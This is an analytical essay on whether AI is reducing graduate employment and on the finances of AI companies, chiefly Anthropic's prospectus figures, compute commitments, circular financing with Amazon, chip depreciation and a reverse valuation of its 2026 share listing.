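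Whether the adjustment is right depends on why graduate jobs did badly. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the adjustment removes an effect that had nothing to do with AI. But AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case graduate jobs are doing badly because of AI and the adjustment hides part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair. Some people quote only the 19%, which has no adjustments.

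The sample is also a problem, because the payroll firm ADP serves mostly larger employers and the study follows only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. The American Community Survey, a national household survey, shows a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely within professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The finding therefore looks reliable for offices in the industries that use AI most, but not for the economy as a whole.

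Deming attributes the weak junior job market to remote work. According to OPB, the New York Fed found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. His explanation is plausible because new staff learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues. In the payroll data, though, adjusting for remote work still leaves a gap of 15 to 17 points. It is also unclear why a shift to remote work that began in 2020 would widen the gap so much in the year to June 2026.

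EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. This is good evidence that something else is hurting young workers too. AI could still be having an effect, because the payroll study compares young people with each other, and a slump that hit all of them equally would not create a gap between them.

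### Why Stanford and Fairlie and Wu disagree

Fairlie and Wu chose summer 2026 because they thought it might be the first graduating season in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 only with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. None of these comparisons showed a statistically significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates.

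The two studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in certain occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. For example, of 100 graduates who entered the labour market in 2022, 50 might have found jobs in exposed occupations, 43 might have found other jobs and 7 might have been unemployed. If the figures for 100 graduates in 2026 were 42, 51 and 7, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by 16% with no change in unemployment.

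Several studies suggest that graduates are being diverted in this way. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored university subjects by how exposed to AI the occupations were that their graduates usually entered before generative AI arrived, so they could include graduates who end up in quite different work. They report that for graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. The Economist also found markedly worse outcomes for graduates in the more exposed subjects, using ten years of surveys by American universities.

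A 5-point fall in employment among graduates in the most exposed subjects means that fewer of them have jobs, not only that they work in different occupations. This can be consistent with Fairlie and Wu's findings. If those subjects account for a fifth of graduates, the fall lowers employment among all graduates by only one point. That is no larger than the rise in graduate unemployment between 2022 and 2026, which Fairlie and Wu could not distinguish from normal variation.

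Some young people may also be missing from the unemployment count. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate, rather than to layoffs or unemployed people having trouble finding work. This conflicts with Kaymak's account of how the effect works. Fairlie and Wu tested for hidden joblessness by adding graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but the broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. If many graduates have been shut out of exposed occupations, most must have taken other jobs or continued studying.

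### Do firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway?

Executives announcing layoffs have a reason to mention AI, because investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or that sales are poor. Fairlie and Wu report that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI a scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it was "not actually good enough" to do the jobs firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a reason to play down the harm they do, but his objection about timing is reasonable.

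From January to September 2025, employers attributed only 17,375 job cuts to AI, compared with 208,227 to economic conditions, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. The figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. Nobody checks those reasons. Commentators sometimes attribute cuts to AI when the employer does not. Amazon, for example, cut more than 30,000 jobs from October 2025 to early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but the company said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*.

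The national figures give some support to the suspicion of AI washing. If AI were causing many additional layoffs, total layoffs should have risen, but they remained historically low throughout 2026. AI must therefore have caused few layoffs, or those it caused mostly replaced layoffs that firms would have made for other reasons. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) adds that hiring of teenagers for summer jobs, which AI hardly affects, also slowed sharply. This suggests a general slowdown that executives could have blamed on AI.

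But it goes too far to call all AI layoffs pretence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that researchers at the California Policy Lab have found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in jobs exposed to AI in California. Companies rarely publish any of the facts an outsider would need to judge their layoffs: whether AI was already doing the work before the cuts, whether the company cut exposed jobs more than others, and whether it later hired people back.

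Layoff announcements also miss most of AI's effect on jobs. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, human resources executives see AI's impact more in merged roles and in jobs they decide not to fill. Companies don't announce the jobs they never advertised. Announced AI layoffs could therefore overstate the number of people who lost a job to AI and still understate the number of jobs AI has removed.

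### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Goldman Sachs economists think AI job losses will come mostly in a downturn, which would explain why layoffs are so low. Lichtenberg reports that the bank expects the low-hire, low-fire market to last through 2027 and displacement to start having a larger impact after that. Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition.

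The argument rests on what happened to routine jobs, such as those of clerks, secretaries and machine operators. Their share of employment fell in steps, during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A plausible explanation is that profitable firms can put off reorganising offices and firing people, which is expensive and unpleasant. When sales fall, they have to cut costs anyway, and once demand returns they find that software can do some of the work.

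Lichtenberg contrasts this with the view of the political writer Richard Hanania, who thinks human psychology limits how far firms will replace people. Hanania argues that a manager might keep staff whom AI could replace for reasons such as loyalty and having someone to share the blame. These are good reasons to expect few layoffs now, but they would matter much less to a manager whose budget had just been cut by a fifth. They therefore fit Goldman's theory at least as well as Hanania's.

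Job losses from AI would be much more visible if they came quickly. If AI displaced 9% of workers evenly over ten years, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the monthly layoff rate of 1%, and few people would notice. If the same losses came within eighteen months, they would add half a percentage point a month, raising layoffs by half, in addition to the layoffs the recession would normally cause.

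Under Goldman's theory, the evidence would appear in a future recession, so the theory is hard to test before then, and Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027. A rise in unemployment would not by itself confirm the theory, since every recession brings one. Researchers would need to compare job losses in exposed occupations with losses in the same occupations in earlier recessions. Office workers usually lose fewer jobs than builders and factory workers, so unusually heavy losses among accountants and analysts would support the theory. So would heavier losses at firms that use a lot of AI than at similar firms that don't. Claims for unemployment benefits could show this quickly. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, already use such claims to follow AI-related job losses in California.

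A collapse in AI investment could cause the recession, which would complicate the test because technology firms would lay off programmers for lack of money even if AI could not do their work. The recovery would provide better evidence. Goldman would probably be right if output returned but the exposed jobs did not, as happened with clerks and secretaries, and its theory would have failed if firms rehired analysts and programmers as soon as customers came back. If layoffs in exposed jobs rose sharply while the economy was still growing, Goldman would be wrong about the timing but not about the danger.

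## Company accounts: revenue, spending and commitments

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than adoption surveys or employment data would suggest. Revenue is strong evidence of use because customers, unlike survey respondents, have to pay. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay per token (a fragment of text, often part of a word). Its revenue therefore rises when existing customers use its models more, as well as when new customers start using them.

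Revenue is weaker evidence of value. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month, and it would be surprising if that company got its money's worth. Firms also pay for trials they later drop. Revenue can also understate value. A programmer who would have paid $500 for a tool that costs $100 gains $400 in value that doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

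Adding up the revenue of several AI companies counts some money twice. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding app and the app's maker pays Anthropic $70 for the model it uses, the two companies together report $170 in revenue.

### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025.

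| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier. It grew 47% over the quarter, compared with 144% in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

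*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the two main reasons Anthropic gave in its filing for the third-quarter operating loss. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing power that it had to rent at short notice, and it recorded $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

The adjusted margin excludes those donations and staff pay in shares. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) gives an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion, which implies about $1.1 billion of pay in shares. The donations may be unusual, but pay in shares is a normal cost, and it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Excluding only the donations gives a margin of about 8%.

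Compute is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. Between those two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by about $4.4 billion, or roughly 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

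Anthropic blames this on demand it failed to foresee. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that capacity bought in a hurry costs much more. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the ratio should fall again as cheaper long-term capacity comes into service. If compute still takes 58 cents of each dollar in late 2027, the problem will be something else, such as falling prices for AI models.

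The figure that got the most attention was Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic had sold these notes to raise money, and the charge was large because investors had come to value the company much more highly. For example, if an investor lends $10 million through such a note and the shares then triple in value, the right to those shares is worth about $30 million, so the company records a $20 million loss even though it has paid nobody anything.

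Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, after using up $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Of the money raised, $110.8 billion came in during the first half of 2026. Even so, using only about $10 billion of investors' money in five years does not fit the common picture of AI laboratories spending cash quickly.

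OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was slightly higher, at about $2.76, yet the company was making an operating profit by the following spring, so OpenAI's 2025 accounts are a poor guide to its position at the end of 2026.

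### Revenue forecasts and results

Revenue is the economic measure on which AI companies have most clearly beaten expectations. In September 2024 the New York Times reported OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2025, and in October 2025 Reuters reported Anthropic's internal revenue targets for the end of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the revenue Anthropic reportedly projected for the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's actual annualised revenue for October.

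| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $20–26 billion | $81 billion by 31 October |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $0.56 billion | $0.97 billion |

Two months before the end of 2026, Anthropic had already reached more than three times its own best-case forecast for the end of the year. Outside analysts were also too cautious. Before the filing, the data company PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, or 170% at most, but the figure in the filing was about 900%. Net revenue retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same customers spent a year ago, so 140% means that they spend 40% more.

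These comparisons come from the two most successful companies in the industry, so they are weak evidence about AI start-ups in general, many of which have surely missed their targets. The forecasts also covered at most about a year. The outcomes of longer and bolder forecasts are not yet known, such as Elon Musk's promise that SpaceX, which now includes an AI business, will have annual revenue of $1 trillion before the end of the decade.

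Beating a revenue forecast can also raise costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented compute at a premium to serve its extra customers, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss.

Mowshowitz attributed the slower growth in the third quarter to rivals' better models and predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth. The first evidence supports that prediction, as October's annualised revenue of $81 billion was about a fifth higher than the third quarter's $68 billion. Anthropic warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. Some slowdown is certain, because another twelvefold rise would take annualised revenue to almost $1 trillion by October 2027.

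### What Anthropic has promised to spend

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or 11 years at October's rate. These comparisons are not very informative, because the payments run until 2045 and revenue is changing fast. The dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) allow a better comparison.

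| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic looks able to meet its costs over the next twelve months. If revenue stayed at October's pace, it would cover the $70.7 billion but leave only about $10 billion for salaries and other costs. Anthropic could cover the rest from the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

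Anthropic's commitments will be hardest to meet from late 2027 to 2030, when payments come to $117 billion a year. For those payments to take up 58% of revenue, as compute did in the third quarter, revenue would have to average about $200 billion a year, two and a half times October's pace. Revenue would pass that level after three more quarters of 47% growth. If it levelled off at $100 billion a year, the commitments alone would exceed it. These comparisons are rough because some of the money will buy equipment whose cost Anthropic will spread over several years in its accounts.

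Anthropic could avoid some of the payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total at the time, depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. Its contract with SpaceX, for example, could cost $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

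If Anthropic books too little compute, it pays a premium for a few months, as it did this summer, but if it books too much, it owes minimum payments for years on machines it doesn't need. It has to choose 12 to 18 months ahead, and its forecasts over periods of that length have been wrong by a factor of three, though so far the errors have been in its favour.

### How durable is the revenue?

Most of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. If net revenue retention of 900% applied to all customers, those already paying in the third quarter of 2025 would account for about $12 billion of the $17 billion in revenue a year later. This helps reconcile the accounts with the Census Bureau's survey, in which the share of firms using AI rose by less than half over roughly the same period. Much of the boom comes from firms that had already adopted AI and now use it more.

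Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that this came to less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Optimists see plenty of room for this spending to grow, while pessimists can argue that a bill that small is easy to approve without checking whether the tool is worth it, and that finance departments will look harder if it grows tenfold.

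Many customers pay for what they use and have made no commitment for future years, while Anthropic's own commitments are long-term. These terms let a customer increase its spending ninefold in a year or cut it just as quickly.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of average size, with 5% of revenue, would cut adjusted operating profit by about a third if Anthropic still had to pay for the compute. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two unnamed customers provided 12% each, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guess that these were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though nobody has confirmed it. Both tools let programmers choose between models from several companies, so they could move work away from Claude without losing their own users.

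Coding is the core of Anthropic's business. Parekh credits the growth mainly to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work. PitchBook rated Anthropic's competitive position highly, partly because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on a coding benchmark, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such leads tend to be short, and Deutscher reports that by late October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Anthropic's revenue is probably safest where customers have built their own procedures around Claude and least safe where they can switch models from a menu.

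Rivals' prices are already affecting Anthropic's revenue. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so it grew 47% from the second quarter instead of 52%. The loss is modest for now, and lower prices may have attracted some of the extra use.

Customers have also started to cap their AI bills, according to Landymore, and some now send part of their work to cheaper Chinese models. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a month on Claude and finds that a model at a tenth of the price can handle 60% of its requests. If it switches those requests, its bill falls to $460,000 and Anthropic loses $600,000 a month, but the firm uses as much AI as before and gets nearly the same benefit. Falling revenue at the leading laboratories would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed its users, though it would be very bad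 for the laboratories' lenders and shareholders.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a developer queries a model a huge number of times and trains a rival model on the answers. If so, Anthropic was selling its competitors the means to undercut it, and stricter enforcement will reduce its revenue in the short run.

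### Circular financing between Amazon and Anthropic

Critics of the AI boom often claim that the same money is going round in circles. The dealings between Amazon and Anthropic are among the best documented, and the money moves like this:

1. Amazon invests in Anthropic. It has put in at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more.
2. Anthropic commits to buying at least $110 billion of computing services from Amazon over the next decade or so.
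3. As Anthropic uses the computers, it pays Amazon, and Amazon reports the payments as cloud revenue.
4. Other businesses buy access to Claude through Amazon's online marketplace, and Amazon keeps a fee.
5. Amazon builds more data centres to meet the demand. If Anthropic's valuation rises, so does the value of Amazon's stake.

Anthropic pools its money, so nobody can tell which dollars go back to Amazon. If Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic returns all of it, that would cover 30% of Anthropic's $110 billion cloud commitment to Amazon. The other $77 billion would have to come from customers or other investors. Google's figures are similar, with up to $40 billion of investment and $121.3 billion of cloud commitments. At most about a third of these sales could therefore be circular, meaning that the seller's own investment pays for them.

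Anthropic's cash figures reduce the worry further. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so customers' payments covered its running costs, including compute. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but most of the buyers there are presumably outside businesses spending their own money. PitchBook warns that Google and Amazon are also customers themselves, and that its view of Anthropic would worsen if retention among the other customers turned out to be weak.

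OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of its $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. That was more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so it needed investors' money to pay at least part of the bill. An analyst estimating the real demand behind Microsoft's cloud sales that year would have been right to discount the sales to OpenAI.

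Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. General Motors set up a lending business in 1919 so that people could buy its cars on credit, and makers of aircraft and farm machinery do much the same. A supplier often understands its customer's business better than a bank does, and an investment lets it profit if the customer succeeds. There is nothing wrong with a sale financed this way if the customer eventually earns enough to pay for what it bought.

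In the late 1990s Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecoms companies that used the money to buy its products. Lucent's sales looked excellent until many of those companies went bankrupt. They had been counting on growth that never came, whereas people who borrowed from General Motors to buy cars could repay the loans from their wages. Anthropic, with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, currently looks more like the car buyers. But its commitments for 2028 to 2030 still depend on growth, and if that growth failed, Amazon would lose cloud revenue and its stake in Anthropic would lose value at the same time.

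### How long do the chips last?

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from companies that have to build it first. Landymore cites estimates that spending on AI infrastructure has reached as much as $800 billion a year. That is roughly ten times Anthropic's annualised revenue. Google and Microsoft had revenue of $127.6 billion and $92.3 billion from all their businesses in their latest quarters, according to headlines on 财经网. At that rate, they would together take in about $880 billion a year. Some of the infrastructure serves the builders' own products, such as search and advertising, so AI laboratories don't have to pay for all of it.

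Capital spending reduces profit gradually. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. If it buys chips for $100 billion, yearly profit falls by $16.7 billion with a six-year schedule, or by $33.3 billion with a three-year schedule. The total is the same, but with the six-year schedule the company reports $50 billion more profit in the first three years. If the chips are worthless after three years, it has to write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

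The choice of depreciation schedule matters most while spending is new. Suppose a company starts buying $100 billion of chips every year. In the third year it writes off part of three batches, which comes to $50 billion on the six-year schedule and $100 billion on the three-year one. By the sixth year the charge is $100 billion on either schedule, because the longer one now covers six batches. The big cloud companies have only recently raised their spending to today's levels, so they are at the stage when a longer schedule raises their reported profits most.

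In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming that their chips would stay useful for too long. He argued that Nvidia releases better chips so often that the old ones have a useful life of only two or three years. The companies disagree about the right number. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years at about the same time.

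A chip can keep earning money for years after a better one appears, though Burry is right that it then loses much of its value. It makes sense to keep running the old chip as long as customers will pay more for its output than it costs in electricity and upkeep, even if a newer chip does the same work more cheaply. Owners can also move old chips from training the largest models to easier jobs, such as answering routine questions.

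Anthropic's contracts are some evidence that AI chips stay useful for longer. According to Parekh, the company has signed five-year leases worth about $161 billion for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom. Anthropic knows what these chips can do and will have to pay for them even if newer chips outperform them, so it presumably expects to use them for about five years. It could be wrong, and it may have accepted the five-year term just to secure capacity.

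The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter also suggests that compute was scarce enough for even old chips to find customers. But a shortage is a poor guide to how long chips will stay useful in normal times. If AI companies' demand grew more slowly than the supply of new chips, rents would fall, and the oldest and least efficient machines would be the first to cost more to run than they earn. A cloud company that assumes a six-year life is therefore partly forecasting demand for AI, and if that forecast is too optimistic, its revenue will be disappointing at the same time.

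## How much future growth AI share prices assume

Anthropic had about $68 billion of annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and made a small operating loss, yet investors valued it at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. They were paying for profits they expect it to make later. It is fairly easy to work out how large those profits would have to be to justify that valuation, and to compare them with Anthropic's results so far.

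### Present value

In principle, a company is worth all the cash it will ever be able to pay its owners, converted into today's money:

present value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

C₁ is the cash available in the first year, C₂ is the cash available in the second, and so on, and r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 due in five years is worth $62 today, and $100 due in twenty years is worth $15.

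For a fast-growing company, distant profits matter more than near ones, because profits grow faster than discounting shrinks them. For example, two companies might each pay their owners $1 billion next year. The first company's payments then grow 3% a year for ever. The second company's payments grow 40% a year until the tenth year and 3% a year after that. At a 10% discount rate, the first company is worth about $14 billion and the second about $151 billion.

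| Share of today's value that comes from | Steady company | Fast company |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 28% | 5% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 20% | 17% |
| After year 10 | 52% | 78% |

Real fast-growing companies usually get even more of their value from later years, because they spend their early cash on expanding. Analysts use the term "terminal value" for the value beyond the years they forecast in detail. It often makes up most of the total, according to CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026), so a little optimism about AI in that number can badly distort the valuation. Buyers may also wait years to learn whether they overpaid, because the company could have two good years whether its price was fair or absurdly high.

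Raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% cuts the steady company's value by about 12% and the fast company's by 17%. Investors base the return they require partly on what safe government bonds pay. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.15% six days before Anthropic listed, as Duprey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*.

### What $1.5 trillion counts

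Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). The company first planned to sell 825 million shares in its listing at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell 980 million at $83. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) puts the whole deal at $107.3 billion, including a private sale of $26 billion. Seven strategic partners bought the shares in the private sale, which generally carry no vote. Duprey later counted 1.127 billion shares in the public sale, exactly 15% more than 980 million, presumably because the banks used their customary option to sell extra.

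Reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different shares. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, explains that the lower figures cover only existing shares, while the higher ones add staff options and other securities that may become shares later. At $83 each, the roughly 13.4 billion existing shares are worth $1.1 trillion, and including the other securities brings the total to $1.5 trillion. Likewise, FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) gives $1.28 trillion for the close of the first day, while ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion. The larger count suits a reverse valuation better, because anyone who buys a share now will have to split future profits with the holders of those extra securities.

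The choice of revenue period matters just as much. When the shares were close to $83, Dina put the price at roughly 40 times the previous twelve months' sales. It is 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue and less than 19 times annualised October revenue. All three multiples are accurate, so a writer can make the shares look cheap or expensive by choosing among them.

### Working back from the price

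The reverse valuation below is an illustration. It uses round numbers for its assumptions and leaves out dividends and any new shares beyond those already counted in the $1.5 trillion.

1. An investor who wants 10% a year for five years needs the company's value to grow by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61. That takes $1.5 trillion to $2.42 trillion.
2. Suppose investors in 2031 pay 25 times yearly profit, which is generous for a mature company but common for one that is still growing. Anthropic must then earn about $97 billion a year.
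3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $387 billion.
4. Getting there from $68 billion in five years takes growth of about 42% a year.

If revenue instead grows 25% a year and the other assumptions stay the same, it still triples, to about $208 billion. But Anthropic would then be worth $1.3 trillion in 2031, so investors who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation would have lost 14% over five years. To earn 10% a year, they would have needed to buy at a valuation of no more than about $805 billion, which is 46% lower.

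However, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, more than the example requires in a year. If revenue doubled in the first year, it would need to grow only about 30% a year for the next four. Investors seem to expect fast early growth like this. Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* cites an August 2026 Reuters report that the valuation then under discussion rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. If Anthropic reached that, its revenue would need to grow a little over 20% a year from then until 2031.

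The example also leaves out Anthropic's cash, which FutureSearch put at $213 billion, including the money from the share sale. If all of it were spare cash for shareholders, the growth needed would fall to about 37% a year. But Anthropic raised it largely to pay for computing power, so most of it is needed to fund growth.

### Margins, competition and interest rates

Each row of this table changes the assumptions named and keeps the others as they were.

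| Change to the example | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $387 billion | 42% |
| Profit margin of 35% | $276 billion | 32% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $644 billion | 57% |
| Investors pay 20 times profit | $483 billion | 48% |
| Investors want 13% a year | $442 billion | 45% |
| Investors want 13% a year and pay 20 times profit | $553 billion | 52% |
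| Number of shares grows 3% a year | $448 billion | 46% |

Changing the required return alone understates its effect. If interest rates stayed high, buyers in 2031 would also discount later profits more heavily and pay a lower multiple, so the row that combines both changes is the fairer test. A required return of 13% isn't excessive for this company. Damodaran (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that its debt is rated BB+, just below investment grade, and that nobody has yet seen whether customers keep paying for AI agents in a recession.

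Margins are the biggest uncertainty in the table. A profit margin of 25% after tax means an operating margin of about 32% before the 21% US federal tax. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was only 15% in the third quarter, even though it leaves out staff pay in shares. One reason for optimism is the margin on inference, the work of running a finished model for customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in May that this margin had risen from 38% to about 70% in a year, according to Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026). That figure excludes the cost of training the next model, which Anthropic can't skip while rivals keep training theirs. By Duprey's figures, gross profit over the past twelve months was 22% of revenue, far short of what a 32% operating margin would require. The record so far seems to support the growth needed to justify the price well,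 but not yet the margin.

Because the inputs can vary so much, professionals reach very different valuations. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) describes an analysis in which the research firm New Constructs said Anthropic may be worth $144 billion. Divided among all the shares counted in the $1.5 trillion valuation, that is about $8 a share. A month later, three brokers began covering the stock with price targets of up to $150.

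The finance academic Ludovic Phalippou thinks this exercise proves very little. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) jokes that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably comes down to assuming growth of 3% or 3.5% for ever. That overstates the effect, since the same change adds only about 6% for the fast company above. But he is right that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, as the two margin rows show. This is a better argument against claims to have found Anthropic's true value than against reverse valuation, which only works out what a buyer has to believe. Anthropic's growth and margins over the next few years will show whether that belief was reasonable.

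### How users can gain while investors lose

Competition directly affects the profit margin. Suppose an AI system does work that would otherwise cost a firm $100, and running the system costs the AI company $20, for a total benefit of $80. If only one company can offer the system and charges $60, it and its customer each gain $40. If three rivals offer equally good systems and the price falls to $22, the AI company makes $2 and the customer gains $78. The system is as useful as before, but its maker earns 95% less profit on each job. Even if the lower price brought in five times as many customers, the company's total profit would be only a quarter of what it was.

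An investor who had valued the first company on a profit of $40 per job would lose nearly all of their investment, even though users would report in surveys that they were happier than ever.

There is already some evidence of such competition. Damodaran writes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because OpenAI gained market share and some firms moved to cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warns that a price war could undermine the forecast of $200 billion in revenue for 2028. But Anthropic isn't currently selling a commodity, since a commodity seller could hardly have persuaded the same customers to spend nine times as much as a year earlier. The five-year example depends on whether Anthropic can still charge a premium in 2031, after perhaps ten more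 rounds of new models from its rivals.

### What the whole industry would have to earn

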